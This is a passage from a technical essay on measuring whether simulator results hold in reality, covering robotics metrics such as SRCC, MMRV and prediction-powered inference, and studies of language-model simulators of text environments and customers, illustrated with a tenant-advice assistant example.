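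A floor has no such problem, because its friction stays the same whichever controller moves the robot. The tenant's behaviour can change with the assistant. Suppose the developer has followed up properly and knows that 50% of people follow the present assistant's advice and that it helps 40% of them. A new, more forceful assistant persuades 90%. With the old parameters, the simulator predicts that it will help 36% of people, as in the earlier table. But many of those who held back had good reasons, such as savings too small to cover two rents, and the advice helps only 10% of the newly persuaded. The real figure is:

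50% · 40% + 40% · 10% = 24%

The 40% was measured correctly, but it described the people the old assistant had persuaded. Over time, people could also learn that the new assistant tells nearly everyone to move, and stop trusting it. The 90% would then fall too.

Not every change to an assistant is this serious. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) explains that the critique applies when people alter their decision rules in response to a change, but not when they treat it as a disturbance within a stable regime. Correcting a notice period in the assistant's answers is probably safe, but making a cautious assistant bold is not, and training in a simulator is supposed to explore large changes of that kind.

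Language models may be less exposed to the problem than older economic models. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that a simulated person is more flexible than a fixed rule, because a researcher can describe the person's preferences, beliefs and new circumstances and the model will generate a response. The simulated tenant could, in principle, become suspicious of a pushy assistant without any data on pushy assistants. The paper also warns that the model may produce caricatures in situations it represents poorly, so researchers need to test whether it responds as people do.

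Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) devised a direct test in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. About 80% of the shopping tasks went to a good agent and the rest to a bad one, which misread keywords, focused on minor details and searched with incomplete product information. Participants did not know there were two agents. Afterwards, they rated how they had felt at every turn of each conversation. They were more frustrated and less satisfied with the bad agent.

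The researchers then built three simulated shoppers with Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also looked up the three most similar real conversations before each message. They fine-tuned the third on real conversations. For the main test, the second and third could use only conversations with the good agent, and all three then shopped with the bad one.

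Like people, both simulators that used real data showed more frustration with the bad agent, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), Google's shorter account of the work, reports that the simulator with only a prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient. These results are some evidence against the strongest reading of Lucas's objection, since data from one agent helped predict behaviour with another. However, the match was only approximate, and the reverse test, from the bad agent to the good one, covered only the simulator that looked up examples.

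A language model judged the frustration in the simulated conversations, but its judgements agreed only weakly with what real participants reported feeling (a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human observers did no better, at 0.12. The test therefore shows that the simulators looked frustrated to an observer, which may be enough for studying conversations but is weak evidence about a private decision like the tenant's.

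All three simulators were also easy to recognize. A classifier trained on thousands of real and simulated conversations reached 99% accuracy, and gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.4% of being human. Even a simple classifier that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. A simulator can therefore respond sensibly to a new agent without passing for a person. AutoSim's classifier had only 82 turns of reference conversation, which was enough to detect the default prompt but not the fine-tuned version. A classifier with more data might have detected both.

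ConvApparel tests how people adapt within one conversation. Lucas's objection also covers slower changes, which happen after people have used an assistant for months or heard about it from friends. ConvApparel can't capture these because its shoppers meet an unfamiliar bad agent only once. A comparable test for the tenant example would fit a simulator to people advised by a cautious assistant, then use it to predict how many people would follow a bolder assistant's advice and what would happen to them.

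That test would mainly check the user simulator. The exit fee in a lease does not depend on which assistant the tenant consulted, so that part of the outcome simulator could keep its fitted values. The time it takes to find a new tenant could change, however. One person following the assistant's advice would not affect it, but if the assistant persuaded hundreds of tenants in the same city to leave that spring, far more flats would be empty, and an estimate based on past letting records of how long her flat would stay empty would be too short.

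## How roboticists measure whether simulated results hold

A simulator can fit its data and still mispredict how a new policy will perform. Roboticists therefore compare simulated results with results from a real robot, using several measures that differ in how much physical testing they require and which errors they can detect.

### Replaying recorded actions

The cheapest check uses recordings that already exist. Engineers take a recording of a real robot, give the simulator the same starting position and the same commands, and measure how far the simulated movement departs from the recorded one. If x_t is the gripper's recorded position at step t and x′_t is its simulated position, the replay error over T steps is:

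(1/T) · Σ ‖x_t − x′_t‖, summed over the steps of the recording

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, used this error plus a similar one for the gripper's rotation to build SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot test setups. They searched for the joint stiffness and damping that minimized the combined error. When the simulated arm replayed the commands from a successful pick-up of a drinks can, it missed the can before the search and picked it up afterwards.

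In a replay, the commands come from the recording, so the policy never reacts to the simulated camera images. A simulator could have zero replay error and still produce images that make every policy fail. Replay also tests only the recorded movements. For the tenant, a developer could take the records of someone who gave notice on 1 March, enter the same decision into the outcome simulator, and compare the simulated exit fee and letting time with the real ones. This would test only forecasts about decisions people have already made.

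### Correlation across policies

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by whether differences between policies in simulation also appear in reality. Their measure is the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). Let s_i be policy i's score in simulation, r_i its score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ the averages over all the policies tested:

SRCC = Σ (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √( Σ (s_i − s̄)² · Σ (r_i − r̄)² )

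The SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation. An SRCC of 1 means the plotted points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The measure requires real trials of every policy in the comparison, whereas the performance gap, as Aljalbout and colleagues define it, can be measured for a single policy.

Kadian and colleagues tested whether simulated navigation results hold on a real robot. A small wheeled robot called LoCoBot had to reach a point in a room it had never seen, using a camera and a sensor that gave its position. At each step, it could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into the simulator Habitat to create a virtual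 copy.

The researchers trained nine navigation models in simulation, then ran each one in the real and simulated versions of the room. Every model attempted five routes in each layout, three times per route, for 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours. The researchers scored the models by success rate and by SPL, which also accounts for how close the robot's path was to the shortest one.

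With settings close to those of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition held entirely in simulation, the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) was 0.60 for success weighted by path length (SPL) and 0.18 for success rate. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. When the models were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs were in a different order in simulation than on the robot.

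Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes movement smoother for human players. The trained models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Habitat also measured the length of a slide as a straight line, even if that line went through the wall, so some paths scored better than the best possible route. The real robot's bump sensors stopped it whenever it touched something, so the shortcuts failed.

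Kadian and colleagues then tuned the simulator to maximize the SRCC. They tried it with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with sliding off and no movement error, raised the SRCC to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and reduced the number of misordered pairs to five.

The change can be seen by comparing two of the models, which both estimated distances from colour images. One was trained with sliding on, and the other with sliding off and noise added to its movement.

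| SPL | Trained with sliding | Trained without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, challenge settings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Simulator, sliding off | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Real robot | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Turning sliding off put the two in the right order, although the scores themselves were then too low.

The improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers used the real results of nine models to choose the best of 22 settings, then reported the SRCC on the same nine models. They did not test the tuned simulator on any other models. With only nine models, a standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, before any allowance for the tuning. I trust the change to sliding more than the change to movement error, because real robots stop at walls. Real robots also move imprecisely, so the chosen setting for movement error looks wrong. Kadian and colleagues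 suggest that their model of the error did not match the conditions in the room.

An error that is the same for every policy also does not affect SRCC. If a simulator overrates every policy by 0.2, its SRCC is still 1, so a high SRCC does not show that the best policy is safe to use.

### What counts as a point in the correlation

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, used SRCC to study whether simulation could show which of five pre-trained visual representations is best for real robots. A pre-trained visual representation is a neural network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers for a policy to use. The researchers trained policies on top of each network and tested them on tasks such as pushing a cube and opening a drawer.

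They first compared the real results with scores on CortexBench, an existing set of 17 simulated tasks. The SRCC was −0.475, so higher scores on the benchmark tended to go with lower scores on the robots. They then built simulated versions of their own tasks, matching the robots, objects, camera positions and number of training demonstrations. They also tested the last version of each policy rather than the one that did best on validation trials, because running those trials on a physical robot would take too long. With these changes, the SRCC rose to 0.895.

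The increase shows that copying the real conditions helps, including mundane ones such as the amount of training data. But the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

The correlation also treats each combination of network and task as a separate point. In both simulation and reality, reaching for a position was easy and pushing a cube was hard, which raises the SRCC even if the simulator is poor at distinguishing between networks. Someone choosing a network would care more about each one's average over the four tasks. The correlation between the five networks' simulated and real averages, calculated from the published success rates, is about 0.63. An assistant's developer could make the same mistake by counting each pairing of an assistant and a type of question as a point. A high correlation might then show only that the simulator correctly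 reproduces tenancy questions being harder than questions about televisions.

In that comparison, Silwal and colleagues trained the simulated policies on simulated demonstrations and the real policies on real ones. Most of the simulation-trained policies failed on the real robots. Policies for reaching a position succeeded 80 to 97% of the time in simulation and never on the real arm. An exception was a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning, which succeeded in 90% of real trials. A simulator can therefore be good for choosing a method even when the policies trained in it fail on real robots.

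### Weighing the ranking errors

Li, Hsu and colleagues point out two weaknesses of Pearson correlation. It is lower when the relationship between simulated and real scores is curved, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. When the policies are almost equally good, chance differences in a few real trials can also change it a lot. Rank correlation solves the first problem, but it penalizes swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping a good one and a bad one.

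Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For policies i and j with real success rates R_i and R_j, the violation V(i, j) is |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order and 0 if it does not. Each policy counts by its worst violation, and the measure averages these over the N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) · Σ max V(i, j), with the maximum over j and the sum over i

Suppose two simulators score three robot policies as follows.

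| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Each simulator ranks one pair in the wrong order, so both have the same rank correlation. Simulator X swaps A and B, which differ by 0.05, so its MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3, or about 0.03. Simulator Y swaps B and C, which differ by 0.35, so its MMRV is about 0.23. Someone who relied on Simulator Y to choose between B and C would pick the worse one and get half as many successes.

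MMRV needs the same real data as SRCC. It also depends on which policies the engineers include. If the policies' real success rates all lie within 0.05 of each other, MMRV cannot exceed 0.05, even if the simulator ranks the policies in reverse order.

SIMPLER did well on both measures. For six policies on three kinds of task with a Google robot, the average MMRV was 0.056 and the average correlation was 0.92. Ranking the same policies by a common offline measure, how closely a policy's actions match a human demonstrator's in recordings kept out of training, gave an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.31. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for running robot trials with very little human supervision, even found that closer matches went with worse real performance. An assistant whose replies more closely resemble an expert's may likewise give advice that works out worse.

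To test which features of SIMPLER mattered, the researchers also replaced the fitted joint settings with two less accurate sets on the can task. Replay error rose from 0.131 to 0.267 and 0.432, and MMRV rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100. Replay error was therefore a useful early warning of higher MMRV, at least on that task.

The researchers compared two ways of producing the simulated camera images. One pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the objects' surfaces to real ones. The other varied the scene's appearance widely, as domain randomization does in training, and averaged the results. Matching worked better, with an MMRV of 0.056 against 0.143, because some policies were much more sensitive than others to unfamiliar images. Variation that makes a policy robust during training can therefore make comparisons of finished policies less reliable.

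Partial matching could also make results worse. In a test with three policies on drawers, adding only the real background left MMRV at 0.087, the same as with no matching. Matching the drawer as well raised it to 0.142, and it fell to 0.050 only when the robot's colours were matched too. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies within a scene disrupt the policies.

None of these scores guarantees that a simulator will correctly predict how the next policy performs. AutoEval tested SIMPLER with other policies and found that it matched reality well in some cases but not in others. One policy did very poorly at putting a toy aubergine in a simulated sink but often succeeded with the real one. AutoEval concluded that SIMPLER's usefulness depends on the policy, so its good results with six policies may not hold for others.

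### Predicting which controllers will transfer

SRCC and MMRV give one score to a whole simulator. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, instead predict which individual controllers will behave on the robot as they do in simulation. They start from the suspicion that the best controllers in simulation are often the ones that exploit its errors. Their method works alongside artificial evolution:

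1. Evolve controllers in simulation.
2. Run one of them on the physical robot and measure how much its behaviour differs from the simulated version.
3. From the controllers tried so far, estimate this difference for all the others, on the assumption that controllers with similar simulated behaviour will transfer similarly.
4. Continue the evolution with two goals, a high simulated score and a small predicted difference, and occasionally choose another controller to test on the robot.

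With about ten physical trials, the method found controllers that performed well and transferred for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one with eight motors. Ten trials would be far too few for a reliable SRCC. They can be enough here because the method only has to find a region where a good controller exists and the simulator is roughly right, rather than describe the simulator's errors everywhere.

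A drawback is that the search avoids any behaviour the simulator models badly, even if that behaviour would be excellent in reality. An assistant trained this way might learn not to recommend subletting just because the simulator had been wrong about it in a few real cases. The method also assumes that similar behaviours transfer from simulation to reality about equally well, but two plans for ending a lease can look almost identical and turn out differently because of one clause.

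### Correcting a simulated average with a few real trials

Roboticists sometimes want to know how well a single policy performs on average in the real world. They can estimate this with prediction-powered inference, which combines many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. Astronomers, for example, can use it to estimate how many galaxies are spirals, with people labelling a small set of images and a computer-vision model labelling the rest.

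The method needs paired cases, in which both the simulator and reality provide a score for the same situation. If f is a simulated score and Y a real one, the estimate is:

corrected estimate = average of f over all simulated cases + average of (Y − f) over the paired cases

Suppose an outcome simulator scores an assistant's advice to 10,000 tenants on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.70. The developer picks 100 of these tenants at random and finds out how they actually fared. For those 100, the simulated average is 0.72 and the real average is 0.58. The corrected estimate is:

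0.70 + (0.58 − 0.72) = 0.56

This is slightly below the real average of 0.58 because the simulator gave the 100 tenants somewhat better prospects than the 10,000 as a whole.

The width of the confidence interval depends on two kinds of variation. Let σ_d be the standard deviation of the differences Y − f across the n paired cases, and σ_f that of the simulated scores across the N simulated cases. In large samples, the 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by about:

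1.96 · √( σ_d² / n + σ_f² / N )

If σ_d is 0.25 and σ_f is 0.30, the interval for the tenants is 0.56 ± 0.05. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, the 100 real cases alone would give 0.58 ± 0.07. Simulating a million tenants instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs. To halve the interval, the developer would have to follow about 400 tenants.

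A constant bias does no harm. If the simulator overrated every tenant's outcome by exactly 0.14, the differences would not vary at all and the correction would be perfect. What matters is whether the simulator can tell which cases will go better than others. Even with unlimited simulation, the method saves real trials only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and real scores across cases, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the real scores, this condition becomes:

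ρ > σ_f / (2 · σ_Y)

When simulated and real scores vary equally, the correlation has to be above 0.5.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to robot arms with a framework called SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled the other objects. They also tested π0, a general-purpose policy, on putting objects into a box. Each analysis used 60 paired cases and hundreds or thousands of simulated cases with other objects.

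For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the average 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that reduction with hardware alone would take about a third more trials, because interval width shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Across the cases where simulation was informative, the method saved 20 to 25% of hardware trials, or slightly more.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation across paired cases | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
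|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, the simulated average was close to the real one (0.93 against 0.98), but the simulator saved no trials. The real robot almost always succeeded, so there was little variation to predict, and the simulated robot failed on the wrong objects. For the tomato policy, the simulated average was further off in relative terms (0.19 against 0.25), but the simulator saved the most trials because it better predicted which objects would be difficult.

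To get correlations this high, Badithela and colleagues averaged the simulated results for each real starting position over 20 positions within a square two centimetres wide. They did this because tiny differences in lighting or placement can determine whether a robot succeeds or fails from the same position. They also used confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. A rival method often gave narrower intervals, but in some tests on artificial data with a known average, they missed that average more often than they should have, especially as the amount of simulated data grew.

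The guarantee requires the paired cases to be a random sample from the same population as the other simulated cases. SureSim only approximates this, since its extra objects came from online collections and were filtered to resemble the real ones. The assumption could also fail for tenants, because those who answer a follow-up survey may have fared better or worse than those who don't. The correction would then be wrong for those who didn't answer. The Lucas critique also means that each new version of the assistant needs new pairs.

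### Simulators learned from video

The simulators described so far compute movement from the equations of physics. Roboticists have recently begun to test policies inside video models, which learn from recordings how a scene is likely to change. Video models are much more like language models, because engineers don't write the rules and the models can generate impossible events. In 2025, researchers used two video models, WorldGym and Ctrl-World, to evaluate policies on tasks similar to those in the models' training data.

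In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested policies beyond familiar tasks. They further trained Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, on recordings of robots. Given the first images from a two-armed robot's four cameras and the robot's next movements, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to choose its next movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot completed the task.

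The researchers compared these verdicts with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the video model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, and its simulated success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the simulated rates were too low throughout, so researchers could use the model to compare versions but not to predict how often each would succeed.

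They also used an image editor to add unfamiliar things to the scenes, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Across these changes, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The model was less informative about which policy was best with unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly.

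Simulators may be most useful for tests that would be dangerous to run in reality. In one simulated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This confirms that the failures were real, but it doesn't show how many dangerous behaviours the simulator would miss, because the researchers report only examples that had appeared in simulation.

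The video model also had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. An outcome simulator can similarly invent a clause in the tenant's lease, which a person is less likely to notice than an extra object in a video. Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent video of a minute or more as a future goal, while an outcome simulator for the tenant has to cover a year.

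## What the same measurements show for text simulators

Researchers have made similar comparisons between text simulators and reality. The comparisons are most exact when a program records the true state of the simulated world, as in a text game, and less exact when the simulator plays a person.

### Text games with a recorded state

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday and scientific processes. For each test, they gave it the true state of every object, the player's action and, in most versions, the game's rules. GPT-4 predicted the next state, and they compared its prediction with the state the game's program computed.

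A player's action changes some things in a game directly, and the game changes others by itself. When the player turns on a tap, the action changes the tap from off to on, and the game then fills the cup in the sink. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes and at most 49.7% of the others. When it had to predict both together, its best score was 59.9%. At that rate, it would get ten steps in a row right less than 1% of the time. The tenant's notice directly changes only the status of her lease. The landlord, the employer and the housing market determine most of what else happens to her that year, so her simulator would depend mainly on the kind of prediction that GPT-4 got wrong more often.

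These results are now mostly of historical interest. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a model on the same games by reinforcement learning, with a simple reward for correct predictions. This raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 34.7 points where the state stayed the same, but by only 8.9 points where it changed.

Training a simulator on records from the environment itself can make it much more accurate. *From Word to World* fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded sessions from each of several environments. In ALFWorld, a text version of household chores, the Qwen simulator's prediction matched the environment's response exactly 99.9% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples in its prompt, matched it 77.0% of the time. In WebShop, an online shop with open-ended searches, Qwen matched 79.1% of the time and Claude 56.7%.

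The researchers also ran seven agents (language models that act step by step) in each environment and in its simulated version. They do not report an SRCC or an MMRV, but readers can calculate both from the published success rates.

| Environment | Simulator | Exact next-state accuracy | SRCC | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | Qwen | 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| ALFWorld | Llama | 99.7% | 0.99 | 0.05 |
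| SciWorld (science experiments) | Qwen | 98.6% | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| SciWorld | Llama | 98.6% | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| WebShop (shopping) | Qwen | 79.1% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| WebShop | Llama | 77.2% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The two SciWorld simulators predicted the next state equally well, but the Qwen one was much worse at ranking agents. It gave GPT-4-turbo a success rate of 50.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a rate of 45.6%, when their real rates were 36.8% and 66.0%. The WebShop simulators got more than a fifth of the next states wrong but still ranked the agents fairly well. Single-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a text simulator can compare policies. But there were only seven agents, and one very weak agent, GPT-4o-mini, raises all the correlations.

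The simulators had learned only from GPT-4o's sessions, and they were less reliable for agents that behaved differently. The researchers measured this by taking the actions an agent had chosen in the simulator and replaying them in the real environment. In one SciWorld test, GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions succeeded 0.49 times as often as it did when working directly in the real environment. Training the simulator on the same number of sessions from four different agents raised this ratio to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. A tenant simulator fitted to conversations with one careful assistant may also need conversations with different assistants before it can score a careless one.

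WebShop also includes a decision that an agent can't take back, because buying a product ends the session. The researchers let each agent simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, all seven agents improved, by 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points. Allowing more checks did not reliably increase the gain. The tenant might use an outcome simulator in much the same way before giving notice, but the WebShop simulator was trained on 70,000 sessions in which a program recorded what happened.

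### Agents trained in simulated environments

Simulators can be used to train agents as well as rank them. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, in which a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B simulates the environment. The model takes as input the agent's action, the session so far and some similar past sessions, reasons about what should follow, and generates the next state and the reward. It also generates new tasks based on those the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

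The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning in DreamGym and tested them in the real environments. The table shows success rates for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the real environment (80,000 steps) | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| In simulation only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
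| In simulation, then 5,000 real steps | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Agents trained only in simulation came close to those trained in the real environment in WebShop, although some other agents fell up to 9 points short in ALFWorld. Combining simulation with a small amount of real experience usually produced a better agent than real experience alone. WebArena, a set of working websites, is hard to reset between attempts, so reinforcement learning had barely worked there before. The simulator brought its largest relative improvement there, but the agents still failed most tasks. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its results table shows 9.1 to 14.5% for agents trained only in simulation.

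The agent's reinforcement learning was "simulation only", but the simulator had learned from recorded sessions in the real environments. Such records are plentiful for public benchmarks, but a developer would have to collect them for tenancies. Transfer also depended on how similar the environments were. Agents trained for WebShop did well in WebArena, which also consists of web pages, but agents trained for either did much worse in ALFWorld.

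The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends the approach to seven kinds of environment, including search engines, computer terminals and Android phones, with a simulator trained on more than 10 million recorded sessions. It reports larger gains from simulated training than from real training alone. The suggested reason is that a designer can make the simulator present difficulties that real environments rarely present on request. For instance, a designer can tell it to return incomplete search results so that the agent has to practise looking further.

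Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that training needs varied, informative and causally sound experience more than perfect realism. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) makes a similar argument with the example of a weather tool. If the simulated tool reports light rain in Seattle on a dry day, the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and read the answer correctly.

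The argument holds when the agent is learning a procedure. It would apply to an assistant that learns to ask the tenant about her break clause, since asking is useful whatever the terms of the simulated clause. But the tenant's decision also depends on how likely employers are to withdraw offers and how long flats stay empty. If the simulator gets these wrong in the same direction every time, the assistant learns to give the wrong advice.

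All these environments also have a program that can check whether the agent succeeded. Liu and colleagues, who rely on such programs to test simulated software tools, caution that results of this kind need separate validation before anyone applies them to environments with implicit rules or nothing to execute. Simulations of people are one example.

### Simulated customers and 451 real ones

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The agent works for an airline or a shop, and has a database, tools and company policies to follow. Normally, a language model plays the customer from written instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. In this study, people recruited online in the United States played the customer instead. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, and everyone dealt with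 the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. After each conversation, the participants answered questions about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again.

Zhou and colleagues summarize how closely a simulator resembles these people in a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = [ D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval ] / 6

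D1 to D4 score the four parts of the behavioural gap, from communication style (D1) to reactions to errors (D4). Each is an average over several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If M is the simulator's value on a measure and H the human value, the score for that measure is:

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. This gives a score of about 48, where 100 means the two values match.

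ECE, or expected calibration error, measures the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the difference at each level, and average the differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. Eval compares the simulator's answers to the questionnaire with people's, and is 100 when they agree completely.

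The table shows the index for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the lowest-scoring of the four specialized ones, a version of HumanLM trained to reproduce people's opinions. The human column compares the three groups of people with one another.

| Part of the index | Between human groups | DeepSeek-V3.1 | HumanLM-opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.1 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 19.5 |
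| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 38.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 50.7 |
| Agent's success rate, 100 · (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 80.8 |
| Questionnaire answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 61.6 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **46.9** |

More than 40% of the difference between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from communication style, and less than 5% comes from the agent's success rate. The index weights every part equally, but a developer who wants to know whether advice works would probably give less weight to style, which includes how often customers use dashes. The index also compares averages over all conversations, so a simulator could score high without resembling any individual customer.

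The simulators were too cooperative. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human customer identified himself with only a name and postcode, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote complete, friendly sentences, thanked the agent for its help, and finished in three turns. Real customers were also more likely than the simulators to complain or accuse the agent when something went wrong.

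Such customers make the agent's work easier. By τ-bench's automatic check, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. Its rate was lower with all four specialized simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialized simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions, since these simulators also scored poorly on the index.

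The automatic check is itself unreliable. People said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the cases the check recorded as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it recorded as successes. The rise from 63.6% to as much as 77.8% therefore shows that simulated customers change what the check records, but a developer can't use it to work out how many more customers would be satisfied.

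The simulators also rated agents too generously. The researchers examined GPT-5.1 most closely. On a three-point scale of how human-like the agent seemed, its average rating was 1.11 points above people's, or 55% of the scale's range. Its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the range, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. If an evaluator judged the tenant's simulated year the same way, it could record her lost deposit correctly and still rate the advice too highly.

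More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's score on the index with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The two were reliably linked only among OpenAI's GPT models. The older and cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 73.5 and GPT-5 at 72.4. Training a model to be a clear and patient assistant may make it behave less like a customer, so developers can't assume the next model will be a better simulator.

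Telling a model about these faults did not fix them either. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

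The human figures have limits too. The participants were playing a part, and someone who had really lost money might be much less patient. Most were native English speakers. Each task had only three human conversations, and people dealt with only one agent. The researchers used a language model to remove low-quality conversations, including those where participants had not played their part properly. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If this filter tended to remove difficult customers, the true gap between people and simulators would be larger than the measured one. The measure of reactions to errors also counts certain words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

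### Differences between groups of people

A simulator that resembles the average customer may still represent some customers badly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. To select the 18, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o also simulating the customer, then took three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%.

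The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. It succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a long-run success rate of 20% on a task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks at 0% were probably easier than they looked. This explains little of the error at 60%, and it can't explain the differences between groups, because the tasks and simulated results were the same for every group.

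| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
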